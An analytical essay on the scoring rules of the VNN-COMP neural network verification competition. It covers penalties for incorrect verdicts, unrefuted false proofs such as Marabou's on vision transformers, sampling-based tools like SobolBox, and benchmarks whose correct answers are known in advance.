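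Strong verifiers do not always find a counterexample to an incorrect unsat verdict. On three instances with large image classifiers, MN-BaB and VeriNet refuted CGDTest's unsat verdicts, but α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, reached no verdict. If MN-BaB and VeriNet had not competed that year, all three incorrect verdicts would have counted as correct.

A false proof is more likely to be caught when more tools attempt the same instance. Suppose a counterexample exists and each other tool has a one in three chance of finding it, independently of the rest. The false proof then goes undetected two times out of three with one other tool, and about 13% of the time with five. In practice the figure for five is probably higher, since most tools search with similar gradient-based attacks and tend to miss the same counterexamples.

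In the result tables, an accepted sat is therefore stronger evidence than an accepted unsat. The organisers replayed the violation for each accepted sat, whereas an accepted unsat means only that no competitor submitted a valid counterexample during the run. Some unsat verdicts were never seriously tested.

### Correcting results after the event

The organisers have always left some room for corrections. In 2021 they sent each team its results for review before scoring and reran some benchmarks where necessary. VNN-COMP (2022) published the results on its website in August 2022 with the request "please help audit in case of any issues". After the 2023 runs, the organisers decided to discard the output values in the witness files, and in 2025 they were still settling the tolerance four months after they presented the results. In both years they changed how they read witnesses that the tools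 had submitted during the run. For instance 20, a new witness arrived after the run, and they did not let it affect the scores.

There are good reasons to refuse late counterexamples. The competition measures what a tool can do within a time limit on a fixed machine, and a counterexample found after a week of searching does not show that. The ranking would also never be final, because anyone could reopen it. Late searches would be selective too, since teams would look hardest at the claims of rivals ranked just above them, and a tool that nobody examined would keep its false proofs.

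These are strong reasons not to give α,β-CROWN its points back, because it failed to deliver the witness on time and every other tool had to meet the same requirement. They are much weaker reasons to let CGDTest keep its points. Its proof was already false when submitted, and the late witness only revealed this. The time limit is meant to measure how fast a tool reaches a correct verdict, so it is a poor reason to award points for an incorrect one.

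According to the footnote in the 2022 report, α,β-CROWN supplied its evidence late and "thus" CGDTest received no penalty. The organisers could have made the two decisions separately, keeping the penalty for the missing file and still withdrawing the credit for the false proof, or penalising it like any other incorrect result.

A fixed period for objections, say two weeks after the organisers publish the raw results, would resolve most of the concern about finality. Anyone could submit a witness against any unsat verdict during that period, and the organisers would replay it in the reference environment and revise the scores once. To keep the search from being selective, the organisers could use some of their own computing time to look for witnesses against unsat verdicts that only one tool had reported. Replaying a witness takes almost no computing time, so most of it would go to the search.

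## What a wrong answer costs

Whether a verifier that cannot decide an instance should risk an answer or report unknown depends on the scoring rule. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct verdict, sat or unsat, and 0 points for unknown, a timeout or a crash. It deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, including a sat verdict without an acceptable witness.

The deduction for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2021 (Bak and colleagues) and 2022 (Müller and colleagues). The organisers raised it to 150 in 2023, and Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) still note the increase beside the figure in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

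The organisers have also dropped a speed bonus, which in 2021 and 2022 gave 2 extra points to the fastest tool on an instance and 1 to the second fastest. By 2024 every correct verdict within the time limit earned the same 10 points, so a tool with time left gains nothing by skipping a last check, such as replaying its witness.

### From points to a ranking

For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points, divide the total by the best tool's total and multiply by 100. A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores. There were 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, so the maximum score was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0.

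Every benchmark has the same weight, however many instances it contains. A correct verdict on cersyve, which has 12 instances about safety certificates for control systems, adds 8.3 to a tool's overall score, while one on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, adds 0.09. An error also lowers the score more on a benchmark with fewer instances, as nnenum's 2026 results show. The last column gives the score nnenum would have had if it had reported "unknown" instead of each incorrect result.

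| Benchmark | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Score | Score with "unknown" instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 1 | 1,680 | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| cersyve | 3 | 1 | −120 | 0 | 25.0 |
| malbeware (malware classifiers) | 87 | 2 | 570 | 38.0 | 58.0 |
| safeNLP | 841 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 | 77.9 |

Each error on safeNLP lowered nnenum's overall score by about 1.4 points. Its one error on cersyve lowered the score by 25 points, all it had earned there. Even a perfect run on cersyve earns only 120 raw points, less than the penalty for one error, so a single error wipes out any result on that benchmark. A developer with little time for testing should probably start with the smallest benchmarks.

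### When guessing pays

Suppose a tool's verdict is right with probability p. If the tool answers, it can expect

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points. This is positive only if p exceeds 150/160, or 93.75%. Under the earlier penalty of 100 the threshold was 100/110, or 90.9%. In other words, one error now cancels 15 correct verdicts, where it used to cancel 10.

The break-even accuracy of 93.75% is low for a program that claims to prove things. A method that gets one answer in twenty wrong still gains 2 points per answer on average. The sampling-based SobolBox did well under this scoring in 2026, when the organisers accepted 204 of its unsat verdicts and penalised it only twice. Both penalties were on cgan2026, a benchmark of image-generating networks, and reduced its score there from a possible 95 to 0.

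Even so, SobolBox's unproved unsat verdicts added at least 174 points to its overall score. It received 450.8 points, and would have received at most 277 if it had reported only its counterexamples. The added points did not change its place.

### NeuralSAT on safeNLP

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bound calculations with search techniques from SAT solvers. It came fourth in 2026. On safeNLP it gave 390 correct unsat verdicts and 573 correct sat verdicts, and Ladner and colleagues list 86 penalties. Its points were

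963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270,

which the results table shows as a score of 0. Whether a penalty was for a false proof or a faulty witness makes no difference to this sum.

NeuralSAT was right in 91.8% of its 1,049 answers, just under the break-even rate. On the same benchmark, nnenum was right in 94.0% of its answers, just over that rate, and finished with 310 points. With the old penalty of 100, NeuralSAT would have had 1,030 points and a score of 9.5.

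If NeuralSAT had reported unknown on the 86 instances, it would have kept all 9,630 points. The best tools had 10,800, so its safeNLP score would have been 89.2. That would have raised its overall score from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, ahead of PyRAT, which came third with 1,813.6. With even one error on safeNLP, NeuralSAT would have stayed fourth, at about 1,813.3.

### The floor at zero

The published totals confirm that a negative score on one benchmark does not reduce a verifier's overall score. NeuralSAT's benchmark scores add up to its total, apart from rounding, only if its two negative scores count as zero. In 2021, Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, got −2,260 points on verivital, a benchmark of small image classifiers, but its total of 339.0 is the sum of its other scores.

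If negative scores had counted in 2021, verivital would have contributed −321 to Marabou's total. Marabou would have dropped to 18 and finished eleventh instead of fifth, even with the other tools' negative scores counted.

The floor helps by confining the damage from a bug to one benchmark. Without it, Agate's −97,530 points on safeNLP would have counted as −903, more than a third of the 2,400 points available in the whole track. New teams would then have good reason to avoid any benchmark on which they weren't sure of their tool.

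The drawback is that once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further errors there carry no penalty. NeuralSAT's first 64 errors on safeNLP removed all but 30 of its 9,630 points. The 65th removed those 30, and the last 21 had no effect on its score. In 2021, the last 22 of Marabou's 26 errors also had no effect.

The floor also lets a guess raise a tool's expected score at a lower probability p of being correct. If a tool has n correct verdicts and no errors on a benchmark, with n less than 15, a wrong answer removes only its 10n points, so a single guess raises its expected score if p is above n/(n + 1).

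| Correct verdicts so far | A guess pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 15 or more | 93.75% |

A tool that has solved nothing on a benchmark can therefore guess at no risk. In 2026, no tool had an accepted counterexample on four of the regular benchmarks (nn4sys, vggnet16, vit and yolo), so a program that ignores the network and always prints unsat would have scored 100 on each. It would have scored 73.3 on linearizenn, which has 59 unsat instances and one sat instance.

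Its points on almost all the other benchmarks would have been negative and counted as zero. Its overall score would have been at least 473, ahead of SobolBox and just behind nnenum's 489.3. The organisers would surely notice such an entry, but a real tool with a bug could behave the same way on one benchmark and look successful.

A minimum score of −100 per benchmark, instead of zero, would keep most of the benefit. A team could lose at most 100 points on a benchmark, which a perfect result on another could make up, and the program that always prints unsat would finish far below zero. NeuralSAT would have had about 1,595 points in 2026 and still come fourth.

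### How one tool's verdicts change another's score

The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so a tool's score also depends on its rivals. Suppose three tools have 100, 100 and 80 points. If one of the tools with 100 points adds a false proof that nobody refutes, it has 110 points, and the scores of the other two drop from 100 and 80 to 90.9 and 72.7. A false proof lowers other tools' scores only if it raises the highest number of points on the benchmark.

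Uncontested claims by ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, had a large effect of this kind on the 2026 benchmark vit, which has 200 instances on vision transformers. ACT reported unsat on all 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123, followed by Vibecheck, a Stony Brook tool that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, with 111.

| Tool | Points on vit | Published score | Score if ACT had not taken part |
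|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 2,000 | 100.0 | n/a |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,230 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,110 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
| PyRAT | 700 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 630 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| n2v | 200 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

Nothing in the results shows that any of ACT's proofs is false. If they are all correct, the table fairly reflects what each tool achieved. If many are false, ACT gained up to 100 points and α,β-CROWN lost up to 38.5, without any penalty. The tools would have ranked in the same order overall without ACT's vit results, but the gaps between tools are often smaller than these losses.

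Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team found the 2024 competition version of Marabou to be unsound on the vision transformers, meaning it could produce false proofs. The optimisation software that Marabou called could report that no solution existed for instances where counterexamples were expected.

A penalty for the best tool raises the other tools' scores. On soundnessbench, a 2026 benchmark for testing verifiers, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct verdicts and one incorrect one, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck had the most points, 530, and so got the full score of 100. If α,β-CROWN had reported unknown on that one instance, it would have had 590 points and a score of 100 instead of 83.0, and Vibecheck would have scored 89.8.

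### Should a false proof cost more than a false alarm?

VNN-COMP deducts the same number of points whether a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds or wrongly reports that it is violated. SV-COMP, the older competition for ordinary software, deducts different amounts for the two errors. Its tools try to prove properties of C and Java programs, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček) describes the 2025 rules, and the 2026 SV-COMP results still refer to a scoring schema from 2024.

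| Competition and verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Guessing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2021 and 2022, either verdict | +10 | −100 | 90.9% |
| VNN-COMP since 2023, either verdict | +10 | −150 | 93.75% |
| SV-COMP, proof | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP, alarm | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |

SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a false proof as for a false alarm, but it also awards twice as many for a correct proof as for a correct alarm. The break-even confidence is therefore the same for proofs and alarms, and almost the same as in VNN-COMP. This heavier weighting of proofs favours tools that prove a lot and do so correctly.

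Three other differences matter more for the problems above. Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected result, so the organisers can recognise a false proof even if no rival refutes it. If no checking program confirms the witness for a correct verdict, the tool gets 0 points instead of a penalty. SV-COMP also divides a tool's points in a category by the number of tasks, so a rival's false proofs cannot lower that tool's score. The formula Beyer and Strejček give for combining categories also has no floor at zero.

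VNN-COMP could divide by the number of instances too, but this would reduce the weight of hard benchmarks. On a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify, the best tool solved 38 of 60 instances and would have scored 63.3 instead of 100. Teams would have less reason to work on the hardest problems.

The main argument for penalizing false proofs more heavily than false alarms is that they do more harm. An engineer can replay a false alarm and dismiss it, but has no such check for a false proof and may deploy the network because of it. VNN-COMP also catches every faulty counterexample, but it catches a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

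To see how much this matters, let q be the probability that the property holds, and let d be the chance that a rival refutes the proof if it is false. An unrefuted false proof earns 10 points, just like a correct one. A tool that reports unsat can therefore expect

10q + (1 − q)[10(1 − d) − 150d] = 10 − 160d(1 − q)

points, ignoring the floor. The break-even value of q is 1 − 1/(16d).

| Chance that a rival refutes a false proof (d) | Reporting unsat pays if q is above | Penalty needed to restore 93.75% |
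|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% | 150 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 310 |
| 25% | 75% | 630 |

If other tools refute fewer than one false proof in sixteen, a tool gains points on average by reporting unsat, however unlikely the property is to hold. This is a reason to raise the penalty for refuted proofs. Doubling the reward for accepted proofs, as SV-COMP does, would increase what a tool can gain from a false proof that nobody catches.

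There are good arguments against a higher penalty. It would make the ranking depend more on luck, because two tools with equally false proofs could end up hundreds of points apart if a rival refuted only one of them. It would also punish tools more in borderline cases, where rounding can make a correct proof look false. Finally, a tool would reach zero sooner, and since scores cannot fall below zero, its further errors would not count against it. A penalty of 310 points per error would have brought NeuralSAT's safeNLP score to zero after 32 errors instead of 65.

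The organisers could treat a sat verdict without an acceptable witness as unknown, while still penalising wrong unsat verdicts. A tool couldn't gain points by guessing sat, because it would earn nothing without a valid witness. Under this rule, α,β-CROWN would not have lost 100 points in 2022 for a correct verdict whose witness it had failed to save. If faulty witnesses caused all of Agate's penalties in 2026, it would have scored about 80 points overall instead of 0.

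The argument for keeping the sat penalty is that false alarms waste users' time, and developers would have less reason to fix them if the competition ignored them. This seems a weaker concern than false proofs. If the organisers made only one change, setting the minimum score for each benchmark below zero would probably help most, because even a large penalty can't lower a tool's score once it reaches the minimum.

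## Claims of proof that no other tool can contradict

A tool that reports sat supplies a counterexample, which the organisers can quickly check by running the network on it. A report of unsat is a claim that the permitted range of inputs contains no counterexample. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can increase or decrease, the range has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and a counterexample may lie at any of them or anywhere in between. The organisers accept an unsat report unless a competitor refutes it.

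Tools could in principle supply evidence for unsat. For the toy network and the claim y < 1.5, a tool could write down two straight lines that lie above the network's neurons, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. A short program could then check that the lines lie above the neurons and add up to 1, which is below 1.5. For a larger network, the tool would have to write down such bounds for every case into which it had split the problem. Some verifiers already produce proofs of this kind, but *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that each method works only with its own verifier, so it can't test the others.

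Currently, the only test of an unsat verdict is whether competing tools can find a counterexample, and on some benchmarks they have almost no chance of finding one.

### Marabou and the vision transformers

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two small vision transformers, image classifiers that split a picture into patches and weigh the patches against one another. Each network has at most 76,000 parameters, but its outputs are hard to bound because the network multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which an ordinary ReLU network never does.

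To get hard instances, the team started with CIFAR-10 test images and allowed each colour value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. It removed every image for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample in 1,000 attempts of 100 steps each, and every image for which simple linear bounds already gave a proof. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

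The attack removed many false properties, so a larger share of the remaining ones is probably true. But it also removed the counterexamples that another tool could have used to refute a false proof. Most tools search with the same kind of attack, and in 100 seconds they are unlikely to find a counterexample that 1,000 attempts missed. The proposers warn in the 2025 and 2026 reports that the benchmark "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers".

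In 2023, only two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, listed the benchmark among those they entered. Marabou reported that it had proven every instance. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, so all of Marabou's verdicts counted as correct under the rules.

Marabou's claims of proof on these networks were not sound. The Marabou team explains the problem in a footnote to its tool description in the report by Brix and colleagues, and thanks the α,β-CROWN team for discovering it. Marabou computed linear bounds for each neuron, then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, as constraints requiring that the input lie in the permitted range, the neurons follow the network's equations, and the output violate the property. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property holds and Gurobi should return "Infeasible". But according to the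 footnote, Gurobi can return "Infeasible" on these networks where counterexamples are expected.

The same fault could occur on the toy network with the false claim y < 0.8. The solver should find an x between −1 and 1 with y ≥ 0.8, such as x = 0.9, which satisfies every constraint. If it instead returns "Infeasible", the verifier reports unsat, even if its own bounds are right and its method is sound.

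The Marabou team does not say whether Gurobi made the mistake or Marabou gave it constraints that ruled out real inputs. Zhou and colleagues mention issues in using an external solver, which could mean either. If Gurobi mishandled products and softmax functions, any tool that gives it such constraints runs the same risk, but an error in Marabou's encoding would not affect other tools. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also used Gurobi that year, though NeuralSAT used it for linear programs and α,β-CROWN needed it for only one benchmark.

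The footnote also says only that counterexamples were "expected", so it isn't clear how many of the proofs were false. Given the filter, perhaps few were. But once a solver is known to return "Infeasible" wrongly, that result no longer supports the correct verdicts either.

A rival team discovered the fault, since the competition's own check had nothing to replay. The footnote mentions no change to the scores, and the report still ranks Marabou second. If the organisers had deducted the 100 points for a perfect benchmark from Marabou's 594.1, it would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT, neither of which entered the vision transformer benchmark. The 2024 report repeats the finding for that year's version of Marabou, so either the fault was still there or the organisers reprinted the note.

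### ACT's 200 proofs

In 2026 ACT repeated Marabou's perfect result on this benchmark. The organisers credited all 200 of its proofs and gave it no penalties. They credited 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark. No tool reported a valid counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues don't call ACT's result wrong or explain it. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, at least 123 of ACT's are too. That leaves at most 77 instances that only ACT proved, and fewer if Vibecheck or another tool proved some that α,β-CROWN missed.

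The 200 are surprising given ACT's results elsewhere. The table compares the unsat verdicts the organisers credited to the two tools on the benchmarks where both have results.

| Benchmark | ACT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 132 | 139 |
| cersyve | 3 | 6 |
| cifar100 | 35 | 127 |
| cora | 2 | 25 |
| dist_shift | 64 | 64 |
| malbeware | 120 | 121 |
| relusplitter | 90 | 96 |
| safeNLP | 139 | 418 |
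| sat_relu | 1 | 50 |
| tllverifybench | 13 | 20 |
| vit (vision transformers) | 200 | 123 |

Without the vision transformers, ACT has 599 proofs and α,β-CROWN has 1,066. ACT did not prove more than α,β-CROWN on any other benchmark, and on cifar100, also a set of image classifiers, it proved about a quarter as many. A tool can be unusually good at one kind of network, but ACT's developers describe a general framework with branch and bound and mention no technique for transformers.

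ACT's ten penalties that year do not show whether its uncontradicted proofs were correct. At least two of the penalties were for faulty or missing counterexamples. Three of the ten were on ACAS Xu, where other tools solved all 186 instances, 139 as unsat and 47 as sat. The organisers accepted ACT's counterexamples on 46 of the sat instances, so it could have given a false proof on only one.

The other seven were on dist_shift, a benchmark of digit classifiers, all on instances that other tools had refuted. The published tables do not show whether ACT claimed false proofs on these or wrote bad witnesses. If all seven were false proofs, ACT reported unsat on 71 of the 72 instances, similar to its result on the vision transformers.

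As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. This would catch a wrong bound for a softmax function if a sample fell outside it, but it would probably not catch an error in reading the specification. For example, a tool that misread the permitted change as zero would check only the original photograph. The samples would agree with the bounds, and the tool would report unsat for every image that the network classifies correctly. Nothing suggests that ACT did this, but such a mistake would produce a perfect score on a benchmark from which an attack had already removed the easy counterexamples.

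ACT is open source, so anyone could test it by widening the permitted change on the same images until an attack finds counterexamples, then running ACT again. If it still reported unsat, its proofs on these networks could not be trusted. If it didn't, the most obvious suspicion would be removed, although a subtler error could remain. The result is unresolved until somebody publishes such a test or examines the 77 instances.

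### SobolBox and the limits of sampling

The unsat verdicts of Marabou and ACT are presented as proofs, but Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, who developed SobolBox, says that its unsat verdicts are not. SobolBox doesn't use the network's weights. It treats the network as a black box that returns an output for each input.

SobolBox first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the permitted range more evenly than random points would. If one of them violates the property, it reports sat. Otherwise it searches around the points with the largest and smallest outputs, using one global and one local optimisation method. It then looks for violations near the best points it has found. These searches give an estimated range for each output. If no output in that range violates the property, SobolBox reports unsat.

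The estimated range contains only outputs that the tool has reached, so it can be too narrow but never too wide. A range that is too narrow can lead to a false proof.

How often this happens depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose the violations fill a tenth of the permitted range along each input, and a tool tries 100,000 random points.

| Inputs | Share of the range that violates | Expected number of hits | Chance of missing all violations |
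|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | practically none |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30 | 1 in 10³⁰ | practically none | practically certain |

Optimisation does much better than this when the output rises steadily towards the violation, but it has little slope to follow when the violation lies in a narrow spike.

SobolBox's 2026 results are consistent with this. Of its 204 credited unsat verdicts, 203 were on benchmarks with five inputs or fewer: 115 on ACAS Xu, 59 on linearizenn, 20 on tllverifybench and 9 on cgan2026. The other was on the Collins networks for component lifetimes, which have at least 400 inputs. SobolBox had none on safeNLP, which has 30 inputs.

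These verdicts were also almost all correct. According to the published counts, other tools proved at least 203 of the 204 instances. The possible exception is on cgan2026, where SobolBox claimed nine instances and three leading tools each proved eight. Other tools' results therefore support SobolBox's record better than ACT's, although SobolBox's method does not guarantee correct verdicts.

SobolBox did much worse a year earlier, when it topped the error list with 437 incorrect results under the small tolerance and 55 without it. The 2026 rule on near misses would have removed most of the 437 without any change to the tool, but Das also changed the search. The version Kaulen and colleagues describe refined its points only with a local method and had an optional deeper mode. The 2026 version added the global search and the search for violations near the best points. The totals don't show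 how much each change contributed.

SobolBox uses a different search for networks with binary inputs and outputs, and it never reports unsat for them. Das explains that a random search can't prove a property for every input. This is a good reason, but it also applies to the ordinary mode.

Sampling did not save time on the small networks where it worked. SobolBox took more than a minute on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, while PyRAT proved each one in under three seconds. The sampled verdicts earned points, but sound methods had already established the same results.

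### Guarantees about most inputs

NNV and its successor n2v mainly use sound methods, but both can also use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that scales to larger networks. Conformal prediction offers more than SobolBox's confidence because it attaches a probability to its claim, but that claim is weaker than unsat, which means that no counterexample exists.

In its simplest form, conformal prediction involves drawing 999 inputs at random from the permitted range, running the network on each and noting the largest output. If one more input is drawn in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the largest output, so the chance that the new input's output exceeds the other 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for a network of any size and doesn't require examining its weights. More samples give a smaller probability.

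For the toy network, the claim that y stays below 0.9995 is false, since x = 1 gives 1, but only 0.05% of inputs violate it. The chance that none of 999 random inputs violates the claim is about 61%. If none does, the method gives the correct result that another random input is very unlikely to exceed the largest output seen. A tool that reports this result as unsat gives a wrong verdict.

Which statement matters more depends on where the inputs come from. If they arise at random, in the same proportions as the samples, an engineer may be able to tolerate a violation on one input in 2,000, or at least plan for it. Rarity gives little protection against an attacker who is searching for an input that breaks the network. Most VNN-COMP image benchmarks concern the worst input in the range, which a statement about typical inputs does not cover.

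Ladner and colleagues credit NNV with 1,028 unsat verdicts in 2026 and n2v with 632, and neither tool had a penalty. They do not break these totals down by method, so a reader can't tell which verdicts are proofs.

On the tinyimagenet benchmark, which uses a large image classifier, NNV took between 29 and 39 seconds for each of its 80 unsat verdicts, while α,β-CROWN took anywhere from under one second to more than 30 on the same instances. NNV's similar times could come from a method that always draws the same number of samples, or from a fixed sequence of bound calculations. Vibecheck also proved all 80 instances, so NNV's verdicts there were probably right whatever method it used.

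### Should unproved verdicts earn points?

There is a reasonable case for admitting tools like these on equal terms. The organisers judge verdicts and cannot inspect the reasoning behind them, so a ban on unsound methods would depend on what developers disclosed. Under such a ban, Das would have lost his points for describing his tool honestly, while Marabou would have kept its 2023 points because its developers believed its method was sound.

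Sound and unsound verifiers are also hard to separate. PyRAT's developers claim that its bounds allow for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a graphics card. Many other verifiers compute in 32-bit numbers without allowing for every rounding error. A strict rule against unsound verifiers could exclude much of the field, including tools whose errors are thousands of times smaller than anything SobolBox might miss.

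Unsound tools can also help to test the others. The organisers accepted 355 counterexamples from SobolBox in 2026. Its search differs from the gradient-based attacks that most tools share, so it might refute a false proof that those attacks would miss. This is a reason to accept its counterexamples, which anyone can replay, but not to reward its unsat verdicts.

The main argument against equal terms is that "no input breaks this network" and "a search found no input that breaks it" are different claims, but both earn 10 points and appear in the same column. An engineer who chooses a verifier by its number of unsat verdicts could end up with one that proves nothing. Equal terms also put careful teams at a disadvantage. A sound tool that runs out of time has to report a timeout and gets no points, while a tool that samples can report unsat on the same instance. On a benchmark where rivals can't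 find counterexamples, guessing unsat carries almost no risk and can lower the careful teams' scores too.

Sound methods still differ from sampling methods when rounding errors are taken into account. Rounding errors can make a sound method fail when an output is extremely close to the limit, whereas a sampling method can fail by any margin, as the spike example shows, and its developer can't say in advance on which instances.

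It would be better to admit these tools but have them mark each unsat verdict as a proof or an estimate. The organisers could then rank the proofs and list the estimates separately. SobolBox would have lost about 224 points in 2026, or about 174 if both of its penalties were for false unsat verdicts that would no longer count. Either way, it would have stayed in twelfth place. The effect could be larger for NNV, which came fifth, less than 100 points ahead of CORA. NNV's developers could easily report which method produced each verdict, because the tool must already have that information.

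Marks like these depend on developers being both honest and right about their own tool. They would not have revealed Marabou's error in 2023, because its team would have marked every vision transformer verdict as a proof in good faith. To catch such an error, the organisers need either a proof that someone else can check or instances known to be false before any tool runs.

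## Benchmarks whose answers are known in advance

Someone who builds a network purely for testing can design it so that the correct verdict is known in advance. Two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track do this. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks, and SoundnessBench contains networks trained to violate the property being checked at a chosen point. Together they hold 160 of the track's 3,373 instances. The tools SuperSimple, CORA and α,β-CROWN received 16 penalties between them that year, all on these two benchmarks.

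### From a formula to a network

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three yes-or-no variables, some of them negated, and holds if at least one of the three entries is true. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause hold. An example with three variables is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c).

Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the choice a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 satisfies it.

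Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU. According to his description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, each network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 to 1, a single hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable, and two outputs. The description doesn't include the weights, but the following ones fit it.

The neuron for a clause should output 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first clause fails only if a, b and c are all 0, so ReLU(1 − a − b − c) does the job. Where a clause contains "not a", 1 − a takes the place of a. For the example this gives

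h₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − c − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(a − b + c − 1)
y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃

If all inputs are 0 or 1, y₁ is 1 when every clause holds and at most 0 otherwise.

The inputs can also be fractions, so y₁ can be 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. At a = b = c = ½, all three clause neurons output 0 and y₁ is 1. Setting every input to ½ has the same effect for any formula whose clauses each name three different variables, because three halves add up to more than 1. The second output, y₂, rules out fractional inputs. For each variable x, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output y₂ is the sum of these distances, so it is 0 if every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

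The specification describes a counterexample as an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

| a, b, c | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | no, the second clause fails |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1.5 | no, the inputs are fractions |

A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct verdict here is sat. If we added the five clauses with the remaining patterns of negation, the formula would exclude all eight choices of values, and the correct verdict would be unsat.

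The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A SAT solver decides formulas of this size almost instantly, so the correct answers can be found without a neural network verifier.

### Counterexamples exactly on the limit

Every counterexample in SAT ReLU lies exactly on the boundary of the specification. In Manino's description, any input that isn't 0 or 1 makes y₂ positive, however close to 0 or 1 it is. Because the outputs of a ReLU network are continuous, y₂ cannot be negative when every input is 0 or 1 either, so a counterexample has y₂ = 0. With the weights above, y₁ cannot exceed 1, so a counterexample also has y₁ = 1.

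This leaves a verifier no room for rounding error. For a satisfiable formula, the true maximum of y₁ is 1. If a tool computes an upper bound on y₁ and rounding turns it into 0.99999994, the closest 32-bit floating-point number below 1, the tool concludes that y₁ never reaches 1 and reports unsat. A tool that treats "at least 1" as "more than 1" makes the same mistake without any rounding.

Writing a good witness is easier. Computers store 0 and 1 exactly, and with whole-number weights the reference run makes no rounding error on these values. A tool that rounds its witness to whole numbers and replays it should have it classed as CORRECT. If the tool submits a = 0.00001 instead of 0 in the example, the outputs are y₁ = 0.99999 and y₂ = 0.00001. The 2026 checker accepts this within its tolerance, but the witness can't refute another tool's false proof.

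A tolerance of 0.0001 cannot make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. Let δ be the value of y₂ at any input. Rounding every variable to 0 or 1 shifts the inputs by δ in total. At least one clause fails at the rounded point, so its neuron outputs 1 there. The shift can change that neuron's output by at most δ, so at the original input the output was at least 1 − δ, and y₁ was at most δ. An input that brings y₁ near 1 therefore has y₂ near 1 or above it.

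### The SAT ReLU penalties of 2026

Four tools solved all 100 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent. The organisers penalised Agate 42 times, SuperSimple 14 times and CORA once. The tables in the report by Ladner and colleagues don't divide these penalties into false proofs and rejected witnesses, but the other counts rule out some of the possible splits.

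Agate's penalties were almost certainly for rejected counterexamples. The bug its developer reported points to this, and the organisers accepted no counterexample from Agate on any benchmark. On ACAS Xu, where the report lists every instance, all 46 of Agate's penalties were on properties that are false.

CORA got credit for all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and 49 of the satisfiable ones, so its penalty came from the one remaining satisfiable formula. CORA either wrongly claimed to have proved that this formula had no solution, or found a solution but submitted an input that didn't pass the check.

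SuperSimple's 14 penalties look more like false proofs. The organisers accepted 973 of its counterexamples on other benchmarks and rejected none, so its code for writing counterexamples seems to work. It also ran on a machine without a graphics card, which makes rounding differences from the reference run less likely.

A further reason is that SuperSimple relies on linear bounds alone for its proofs. With the weights above, such bounds cannot prove unsat for any formula whose clauses each contain three different variables. At the midpoint, where every input is ½, y₁ is 1. For x between 0 and 1, the best linear upper bound on ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so the bounds also allow ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 at the midpoint. They can't exclude an input with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so SuperSimple should answer unknown, but it got credit for 31 unsat verdicts.

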